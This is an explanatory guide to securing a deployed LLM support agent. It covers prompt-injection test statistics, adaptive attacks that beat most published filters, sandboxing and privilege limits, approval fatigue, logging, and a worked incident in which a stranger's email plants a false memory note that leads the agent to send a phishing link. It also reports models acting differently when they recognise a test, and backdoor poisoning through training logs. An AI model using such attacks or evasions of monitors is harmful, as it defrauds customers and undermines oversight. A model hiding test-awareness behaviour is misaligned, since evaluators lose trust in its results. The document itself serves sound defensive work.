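| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A fraudster can easily send the retailer 1,000 emails. Keeping the chance of even one wrong refund below 5% would require a success rate of about 0.005% per email. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, the integrator would need to test nearly 60,000 independent attempts without a single success.

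A cap such as the £50 limit on refunds is much easier to test. A tester can request £51 directly from the surrounding program, without involving the model, and see whether it pays. The tester doesn't need to estimate how persuasive an email would have to be.

Real attempts are often not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. CAISI repeated its attacks on the five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts 82% after only two attempts. The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks in one setting succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries, while the formula predicts 86% after only ten. With safeguards on, the 200-try rate was 57.1%. In a coding setting, no attack worked.

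The reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it in those 99 gains nothing. Anthropic published figures showing this in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The "expected" column applies the formula to the attack success rate against each model.

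| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 51 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Clustering helps the defender, who can examine the ten weak scenarios to find what they have in common. It also makes the overall percentage a poor guide to any particular product's risk. If the retailer's refund emails resemble one of the ten, the retailer's risk is far above 2.64%.

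The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but an attacker who sees the replies can learn from them. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which attempts to make the model break its own rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several turns of conversation. The retailer can reduce the number of tries by blocking a sender after a few suspicious emails, although a determined fraudster will open new accounts.

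### What a pass leaves open

The zeros in Anthropic's table don't rule out weaknesses. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, a result of zero would be compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of situations. The scenarios were not a random sample, and the attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks developed against an older model may therefore miss weaknesses in a newer, more robust one.

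New scenarios can also change a good result quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported, based on Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that no attack had worked in 129 browser scenarios. By September, attacks had succeeded against the same model in 7 of 110 new scenarios with its safeguards off. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the tests may have used different safeguards, but it was too early to call the problem solved.

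Models have still improved a lot. The Decoder also cites a Gray Swan test in which attacks had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, attackers are getting better tests to work from. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for hard cases, but the attacks that succeed still reveal real weaknesses.

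A pass applies only to the system that the team tested, and that system can change without the integrator changing anything. Claude Fable 5.1 sends some requests to older models when a safety filter flags their subject. In Anthropic's browser test, this happened in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. A customer who believed they were using only the newest model was also exposed to the weaknesses of an older one. The integrator should test the whole agent, including any model it can fall back on, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model, someone edits the system prompt, or the parcel tracker gains a new function. Each round should rerun old attacks to check that fixed vulnerabilities remain fixed, and should also include some new attacks.

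Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November 2026 post on LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The audits looked for misbehaviour in general and did not measure prompt injection. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It could have made the model more careful than it would be at work, which would make the results too optimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other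 settings.

The integrator cannot look inside the provider's model, but it can make its tests harder to recognise. A database full of customers called "Test User" with orders numbered 1, 2 and 3 is an obvious sign of a test. The tester can run the same attacks in that database and in a realistic copy, with ordinary names and a normal day's mail around the hostile email. If the agent pays out more often in the realistic copy, the integrator should use that rate.

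## How is a running agent kept within limits?

Software outside the model checks what a running agent tries to do, through measures such as narrow credentials, rules for individual actions, filters for hostile text, isolation from other systems and human approval. Fixed rules enforced where money or data is handled are the most dependable. Filters stop careless attackers, but researchers who adapted their attacks have beaten nearly every filter they tried. People who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

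### Whose credentials does the agent use?

An agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's. LiteLLM's agents used the organisation owner's token, which the October 2026 intruder exploited. The safer approach is least privilege, which means giving a person, program or agent only the access its task needs.

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), describes a way to limit an agent's access for each task. When someone gives the agent a task, the company's systems create a task token that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task covers. The program around the model exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works on one system for one kind of action. The credential stays out of the prompt, so an injected instruction cannot make the model repeat it. Cloud companies have begun to offer the necessary parts.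 Google, for example, has a managed vault for agents' credentials and is previewing agent identities that replace long-lived keys, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Many agents act for a particular person. An office assistant that fetches files for a junior employee should be able to open only files that the task needs and the employee may read. The retailer's support agent is harder to limit because its requests come from outsiders. It acts for the retailer, and a customer's email only starts a task. The program, not the model, should work out which account the email belongs to and request a credential for that customer's records alone. Senders can forge their addresses, so any reply with personal details should go to the address on file.

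An agent with valid credentials can still take the wrong action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the amount is within its limit, so every access check passes. But the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI therefore recommends a separate decision on each consequential action, enforced as close as possible to the system it affects. The rules must also limit the combined total of actions, because ten refunds of £49 each pass a £50 cap but cost the retailer £490.

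### One refund, check by check

Suppose a customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived broken. With all the controls in place, the request goes through these steps:

1. A classifier scans the email for text that resembles an injection and finds nothing.
2. The program matches the email to an account, starts a task and obtains a credential that opens this customer's records for ten minutes.
3. The model asks for the order, and the database returns it. A request for anyone else's order would fail here.
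4. The model asks for a £38 refund. The program checks that nobody has refunded the order before, that the amount is no higher than the price and that the money will go back to the card that paid.
5. The refund is below £50, so it goes ahead without a person. A £120 refund would wait for a member of staff.
6. The payment service applies its own cap and a daily total for the agent. These limits hold even if someone steals the credential and bypasses the program.
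7. The program records the request, the decisions and the result in a log.

The email with the white text fails in the same way. Suppose the classifier misses it and the model submits a request for £900 on a new card. The program refuses the request in step 4 because the amount exceeds the price and the card is wrong, so nobody has to recognise the email as an attack.

A customer who falsely claims that a working kettle is broken will still get £38, because none of the checks on the list can be used to establish whether the kettle works. The retailer had the same problem when people answered the emails.

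### What classifiers and fixed rules catch

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. In the refund example, the classifier in step 1 is a guardrail on input, and the rules in step 4 are guardrails on actions. A guardrail on output could search replies for card numbers.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and the contents of an email can't change them. However, they cover only the cases someone anticipated, and they need clear facts. A rule can compare two card numbers, but it can't judge whether a reply is insulting or whether a customer who asked to "sort out my account" wanted it deleted. Classifiers can attempt such judgements, but they will wrongly block some actions and wrongly allow others.

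Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually detailed figures on those mistakes. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for approval with automatic checks. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier, itself a language model, checks the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more slowly about any action it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in a document can't reach it directly.

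On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

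False alarms matter more as an agent gets busier. If the support agent made 5,000 harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would mean 425 were blocked, and a rate of 0.4% would mean 20 were. Staff could handle 20, but with 425 the retailer would probably switch the classifier off.

Comparing two card numbers takes almost no time, while using a language model as a classifier adds another model call. *Trident* (2026), which describes an experimental agent design with strict outside checks, gives a rough idea of the difference. A run took 34 seconds on average with one model and 96 with another, and the fixed checks and the tools together took less than 6% of that time. Calls to language models, including those that wrote the security rules and read untrusted text, took nearly all the rest. Anthropic's two stages save time because most actions need only the quick one.

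### Gateways and the agents they miss

An AI gateway lets a company run these checks on one server that all its agents' traffic passes through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a small version for MCP tools. It reads each tool's description, labels the tool by what it can do (spend, send, delete and so on), and allows, blocks or asks about each call. On 100 tools it had not seen, its main label matched human judgement 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. A dishonest supplier could mislead it with a false description, because it does not inspect what the tool does.

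A gateway is also an attractive target for attackers, as the LiteLLM incident of March 2026 showed. More fundamentally, it can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) argues that most agents send no traffic through a gateway, because companies increasingly use agents that run inside software such as Salesforce, Slack, Microsoft 365 and Workday. For example, when a Copilot agent assembles a document from a company's files in Microsoft 365, all the work happens within Microsoft's systems.

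The article gives no count to support "most", and it accepts that gateways are useful for agents that a company hosts itself. The support agent is one of these, so a gateway can help limit it if the integrator sends its traffic through one. OpenAI's guide offers a partial answer for agents that a provider runs. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data and applications it can reach, and when it needs approval. The customer can set those limits in the provider's permission settings and ask what evidence the provider will supply about the agent's actions.

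An agent inside another company's software may also have to call an outside system to finish its job. If the retailer used an agent inside Salesforce to issue refunds through the retailer's own payment service, that service could apply the same cap as before. But if the agent reads and changes data only within the other company's platform, the customer depends on the platform's controls.

### What happened when attackers adapted

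Many published defences against prompt injection performed very well when their developers tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises until they beat the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. For most of the twelve defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

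| Approach | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both, against as little as 1% for standard attacks |
| Train the model to resist injections | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for standard attacks |
| Filter text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
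| Run the model a second time on a different task and compare its tool calls | MELON | 76%, rising to 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Adaptive attacks also beat the other four defenses. StruQ is another defense that trains the model to resist injections. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model break its own rules. Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task.

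On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The attackers had advantages that a fraudster would lack, such as ample computing power and, when attacking filters, a readout of how suspicious each attempt looked. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences limited what the agent may do.

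*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing ten defences on five models against a much weaker attacker, who had six rounds of revision and learned only whether an attempt had worked. On the small model GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every standard attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Agents protected by PIGuard or Protect AI's filter also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because these defences removed harmless text that the agents needed.

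Defences that restrict actions did better. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of privileges, held the success rate of the adapted attacks to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also found that few attacks succeeded against Progent, with rates of 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for adapted ones. However, they tried only one adaptive attack on one small model, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. In their tests, Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

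Vague requests were the riskiest. Without a defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For more specific requests, the rates were 64% and 43%. "Resolve this customer's complaint" is also a vague request, so the integrator should give the agent a short list of permitted outcomes.

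How well safeguards appear to work depends on the attacks used to test them. In a later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the outside testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, not against auto mode. Even without the extra safeguards, only 0.09% had worked, so the test could show little about what the safeguards added.

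### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The support agent's sandbox could allow connections only to the model provider, the customer database, the payment service and the parcel tracker. If an injected instruction then led the agent to try to send customer data to a stranger's website, the sandbox would block the connection.

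*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the effect of security controls on agents that run commands on a computer. Attack success fell from 98.3% with no controls to 30.8% with several layers of them, and to 7.7% when the sandbox was added. The controls also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. When Jing repeated 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox, the overall success rate was similar, but the results for individual attacks often differed.

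Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, but sandboxes can reduce how often an agent interrupts people for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer approval prompts in Claude Code when actions inside the sandbox went ahead automatically.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further and separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to pay today's invoice from the packaging supplier:

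1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, a fixed policy checks those origins. It can refuse to pay an account number that appears only in the email.

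If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the customer list, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step.

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks, though estimates of how many fewer differ widely. According to CaMeL's own figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, against 84% for an undefended agent, and had about 2.8 times as much text to process. In *Trident*'s tests, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 42% and 46% of tasks with two models, against 83% and 87% without a defence. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes, which may explain part of the difference between these results. The models also differed, and both of these later teams were comparing CaMeL with their own designs. Ma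 and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of their five models.

CaMeL does worst when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. It completed fewer than one in ten of 45 tasks designed to require this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that most cannot support such tasks.

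Trident tries to solve this by letting the planning model make restricted queries about the text, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and *n* bits can steer the agent towards at most 2ⁿ courses of action. This puts a mathematical limit on an attacker's influence, but the limit is loose because a typical run used at least 19 bits, enough for about 500,000 courses of action. In the tests, the protection came mainly from hiding the raw text, restricting the actions and asking the user.

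Trident completed 54% to 74% of the same 45 tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request. A run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent.

The support agent has no trusted request to plan from, because its instructions come from the customer's email. But refunds are routine enough for the integrator to write the plan once, in ordinary code. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with the order number, a type of complaint from a fixed list, and whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. Even an attacker who controls that model completely can only fill in those fields. They can tick "arrived broken" but cannot enter a new card, because the form has no field for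 one. Emails that do not fit the form go to staff.

### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test for designers. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

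Meta's three conditions are close to the three that Willison blamed for EchoLeak, but Meta's third is broader because it includes actions such as payments and deletions.

The support agent has all three. It has to read strangers' emails and needs the order records, so the retailer has to restrict the third, its ability to issue refunds and send replies. Staff could approve every refund and reply. Meta also accepts "another reliable means of validation", and the fixed rules on price and card arguably qualify for small refunds. Replies are harder to check because a simple rule can miss private details in free text. The credential that opens only one customer's records leaves the agent with little to reveal about anyone else.

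Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a person confirms a warning without thinking.

### Why people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence that users miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

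Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. Yan's independent study is less favorable to automation. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People asked to approve each action blocked about 6 percentage points more of those seven than an automated reviewer did, a small difference for a study of this size. They also had little time to tire, since there were only 18 prompts.

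A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance and did worst, blocking unwanted actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the group asked to approve each action. They mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, then approved the actions when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

People who review an agent's actions can miss problems because of fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes the prompt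 cannot show the problem, because the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere. For example, a reviewer may approve a £38 refund without knowing that it is the fifth to the same address this month.

Approving a request is also usually correct. Even in the Trident test runs that contained an attack, fewer than 9% of approval requests showed the attacker's action. The share would be far smaller in ordinary use, so a reviewer could go months without a good reason to refuse.

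Commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant permission prompts and an automated reviewer they barely control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Asking less often, about larger decisions, may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual actions, although many of those rejections may be unrelated to security.

The retailer could let fixed rules settle refunds below £50 and send only the rest to staff. The program, not the model, should fill in the approval screen with the amount, the order price, the destination card and the customer's earlier refunds. The retailer can also occasionally add fake requests that staff should refuse, which pay out nothing if approved, and count how many of them staff refuse.

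## What has to happen after launch, up to retirement?

Once an agent is in use, its owner has to record what it does, notice when something goes wrong, and be able to stop the agent and repair the damage. The owner also has to retest the agent when any part of it changes and eventually shut it down without leaving working keys or customer data behind.

### What to log

An ordinary log might show that a program paid a £38 refund at 11:02, but an agent's log also needs to show which text led the model to ask for the refund. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), recommends logging the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the model's output, every tool call, the identity behind each action and the model version. Each run should also have a trace ID, a number that the program attaches to every record of that run.

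Suppose the retailer's support agent now has a memory, where it keeps notes between runs. A simplified log of one run on a Wednesday could look like this:

| Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02:10 | An email arrives | Customer 4471 asks when a refund will come |
| 11:02:11 | The program reads the memory | Note 903: customers awaiting a refund must confirm their card on a certain web page |
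| 11:02:12 | The program runs the model | Model version, system prompt version, full prompt and full output |
| 11:02:14 | The model asks for an order | Order 5127, opened with a credential for customer 4471 only |
| 11:02:19 | The program sends the reply | Full text, including a link to the web page |

Note 903 is false, and the link leads to a fraudster. An investigator who starts from the bad reply can pull up every record with the same trace ID and work back to the note. The note should also have a record of which run wrote it, and the investigator can trace that run to a stranger's email. If the database, the payment service and the parcel tracker store the same ID, the investigator can also compare what the agent requested with what those services did.

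Rerunning the model can't replace saving its output, because the same prompt can produce a different answer. But reruns are useful for testing a suspected cause. If the link appears in 18 of 20 reruns with note 903 in the prompt and in none of 20 without it, the note almost certainly caused it.

The agent should be able to add to the log but not change or delete anything in it. Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. A planted note can go unused for weeks, so a seven-day log may not include the email that caused the trouble. But full prompts contain customers' private details, which the retailer should not keep forever. It could store the full text for three months, for example, and then keep only times, IDs and actions.

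### How many organisations can retrace their agents?

Many organisations seem unable to reconstruct what an AI agent did. In a November 2026 survey by Palo Alto Networks, 40% of respondents reported trouble doing so, rising to 46% in financial services. The company surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries. *Palo Alto Networks flags AI agents cloud security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 13 industries.

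The exact meaning of the 40% is unclear. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, writes that these organisations "are unable" to reconstruct an agent's actions. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, writes that they "have been unable" to, which would include a company that failed only once. The survey is also mainly about agents that help build and run cloud software, and Palo Alto Networks sells products for the problems it describes. The figure is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but not that 40% of companies with a support agent would fail to trace a bad refund.

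One likely cause is that agents' actions are logged under a developer's identity or personal access token, as 53% of respondents reported in the same survey. An investigator then first has to work out whether a person or an agent did something. Giving each agent its own identity is an easy fix.

Respondents were also more confident than their answers justified. Riley reports that 97% were at least somewhat confident they could secure their AI applications and their components, but only 36% could monitor how their AI behaved in use and only 30% could detect prompt injection.

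### What detection looks for

Repeated refusals are one simple warning sign. If the program around the support agent refuses ten £900 refund requests in an hour, the cap has worked, but someone is probably testing the agent for weaknesses, and the retailer should find out who.

Attacks that stay within the rules are harder to notice. The security company CrowdStrike points out in *Security for the Agentic AI Lifecycle* that a hijacked agent often does only what it has permission to do. Detection software therefore compares the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If the agent normally makes four refunds a day between £45 and £50 and today makes 31, someone should look at them, even though each is below the cap. Other useful measures are the number of records the agent opens per email, the length of its prompts and the web addresses in its replies.

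These comparisons produce false alarms whenever business changes, such as after Christmas, when many people return presents. A fraudster can also add one more refund each week until 31 a day looks normal. The retailer should therefore have a person read a random sample of runs and make it easy for customers to report a strange reply.

Language models can help to read the logs, but they are open to the same attack. When an investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise a suspicious run, the assistant also reads the attacker's email. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests isolating such tools. They should also be unable to close alerts or change records.

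### An incident, hour by hour

At 09:47 on Wednesday, a stranger emails the support agent a supposed announcement of a new refund policy, and the agent saves it as note 903. The retailer checks outgoing replies for unfamiliar web addresses once a day, at 09:00.

- **Thursday, 09:10: alert.** The daily check finds 37 replies with a link to an unknown website. A member of staff opens it on an isolated computer and finds a form asking for card numbers.
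- **09:15: stop the agent.** The manager on duty has written authority to do this without asking anyone. The program starts no new runs and holds all unsent replies and unpaid refunds. Staff answer urgent emails themselves.
- **09:25: revoke the credentials.** The retailer cancels the agent's access to the database, the payment service and the mail system. Nothing suggests that anyone has stolen a credential, but nobody can rule it out yet. An engineer then tries each old credential to make sure that it fails.
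- **09:45: save the evidence.** The integrator copies the logs, the memory, the system prompt and the settings to a place the agent cannot reach.
- **10:30: find the cause.** The trace leads from a bad reply to note 903, and from there to the stranger's email.
- **12:00: clean the memory.** The agent has written nine other notes since it saved note 903, and two of them repeat the false policy. The integrator restores the memory from a copy made on Tuesday night and adds back only the notes that someone has checked.
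- **13:30: find the affected customers.** Note 903 was in the prompt for 212 runs. A search for the link finds the 37 replies, but staff also read the other 175 and find three in which the agent asked for card details by email. So 40 customers need a warning.
- **15:00: notify them.** Staff tell the 40 customers not to use the page or send their details, and to call their bank if they already have. The message contains no link. The retailer also warns the integrator's other clients through the integrator, since they may run the same agent.

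The retailer's lawyers have to decide by then whether the incident counts as a personal data breach. If it does, British and EU law normally give the retailer 72 hours from discovery to inform the regulator. The EU AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that financial firms and providers of essential services may have further reporting duties under other EU laws.

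Incident guides differ on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containing the attack, whereas *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts revoking credentials and blocking outgoing connections first. In the retailer's case, pausing the agent comes first because another customer could receive the link at any minute and pausing destroys no evidence. Wiping the agent's memory would destroy evidence, so that has to wait until the forensic copy is made.

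Most companies would probably take longer than the retailer does here. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey needed 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, keys and build secrets, and 60% of organisations still had to cancel access for programs and agents partly by hand. Pogorelec notes that cancelling a credential can break other services that use it, which is another reason to give the agent credentials that nothing else uses and to keep a list of what each one opens.

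Cleaning the memory is the least settled part of the work. In this example, the false notes repeat one another's wording, so staff can recognise them. But an agent that summarises its notes every night could blend a false policy into a page of true ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists memory clean-up, forensic reconstruction and notifying others affected among the problems that still need research. Restoring an old copy of the memory is cruder than removing only the false notes, but it is safer if the copy predates the attack.

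### Turning the attack into a test

On Friday, the integrator writes a test based on the incident, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends. The incident report form in Microsoft's *incident response workflow* has a box to tick once the test exists.

The test needs two runs. In the first, a copy of the agent receives the stranger's email. In the second, an invented customer asks about a refund. The agent fails if it saves the email as policy, or if its reply contains an unapproved web address or a request for card details. A test that stopped after the first reply would have passed the faulty agent, because its answer to the stranger was harmless. The integrator should also try several dozen rewordings of the email, or the agent may pass by recognising one particular wording.

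Someone still has to make the repair that the test checks. Here, the program could block any link that leads outside the retailer's own website, and it could tie each note to one customer so that a stranger's email never enters anyone else's prompt. The agent can then return to service in steps, first drafting replies for staff and later sending them itself.

Software can handle some of the response to an incident while the agent is still running. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after a tool call, has the agent repair the damage and then writes a rule to block similar actions in future. It was tested on a coding agent, an agent in a simulated household and an agent that used a web browser. The system detected 542 of 567 incidents with the coding agent. Checking took about 7 seconds, repairing the damage took 11 and writing a new rule took 49.

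These results come from favourable conditions, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the detection rules from the same risk categories that they tested. The agent also judges its own actions, which is unreliable if an attacker has already misled it. The system raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but it made the household and browser agents take 40% to 44% longer on such tasks.

### Stopping an agent or cutting off a model

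"Kill switch" can mean several things. CrowdStrike sells one that cuts off chosen models or providers at an AI gateway, and describes a version that works by type of agent as "coming soon". If the retailer cut off the provider's model, it would stop the support agent, but also every other system that uses the model, such as one that translates product pages.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
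|---|---|---|
| Pause the support agent | New runs of that agent | A thief's use of copied credentials |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Anyone using them, including a thief | Text generation, and actions through any credential that the retailer missed |
| Cut off the model at the gateway | Every system that reaches the model through the gateway | Agents that bypass the gateway or switch to another model, and payments already in the queue |

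Cutting off the model makes sense when the model itself is the problem, for example if the provider discovers a backdoor in it. In the incident with note 903, the model was sound. If the integrator had replaced it and left the memory alone, the new model would have read the same false policy.

None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done. The retailer can warn 40 customers, but it cannot take back a sent email or a card number that a fraudster has seen. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the coding agent's incidents fell into 25 categories. The researchers treated 18 of these as impossible to repair, including posting private files online. They were too strict in some cases, since a programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a leak is permanent.

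A short delay would let the retailer cancel replies and refunds before they go out. The program could hold each reply for ten minutes and send refunds to the payment service once a night. Customers would hardly notice, and an alert at 16:00 could still stop that day's refunds. The delay only helps if something checks the actions before they take effect, so a daily check of web addresses was too slow.

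### Updates and rollback

A new model can respond differently to an attack that the old one resisted, even if it is better overall. The integrator has usually written the system prompt and set the filters to suit the old model, and they may not suit the new one. Small edits to the prompt can matter just as much. If someone adds "be generous to long-standing customers", a fraudster can pretend to be one. Under ETSI's standard, whoever operates the system must tell users before updating a model.

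The integrator can first disconnect the new version's tools, give it copies of a few hundred recent emails, and compare the actions it attempts with those of the old version. The integrator can then send the new version 5% of real emails and gradually increase the share. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it may reveal nothing about attacks, because the 5% may not include any emails from an attacker. The integrator therefore still has to run its attack tests beforehand.

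Security fixes can't always wait for a full round of testing. Organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey already took 18.4 days on average to deploy a fix after finding a problem in their code. The integrator could keep a short set of tests for the worst outcomes, such as a refund to the wrong card, and run those before deploying an urgent fix and the rest afterwards.

If an update goes wrong, the integrator needs to return to the previous version. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, system prompt, tool descriptions, skills, settings, memory and search indexes, so the integrator should save them together under one release number. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends recording a hash of each of these parts, because an investigator who compares only the model's weights can miss a change elsewhere. ETSI also recommends logging changes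 to system prompts and being able to restore a "known good state".

The integrator may be unable to roll back because the provider has withdrawn the old model. In that case, the integrator needs a tested alternative or enough staff to answer the emails. The old release may also contain a weakness that the update was meant to fix, so someone should check which attack tests it failed before the integrator restores it.

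### How an attack can return through feedback

The stranger's email and the 40 bad replies are still in the logs after the incident. If the integrator trains the model on logged conversations every few months, it could teach the next version to ask customers for their card details. The fault would then be in the weights, where cleaning the memory would not remove it. Forty examples may be too few, but Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a slower attack could leave that many in the logs.

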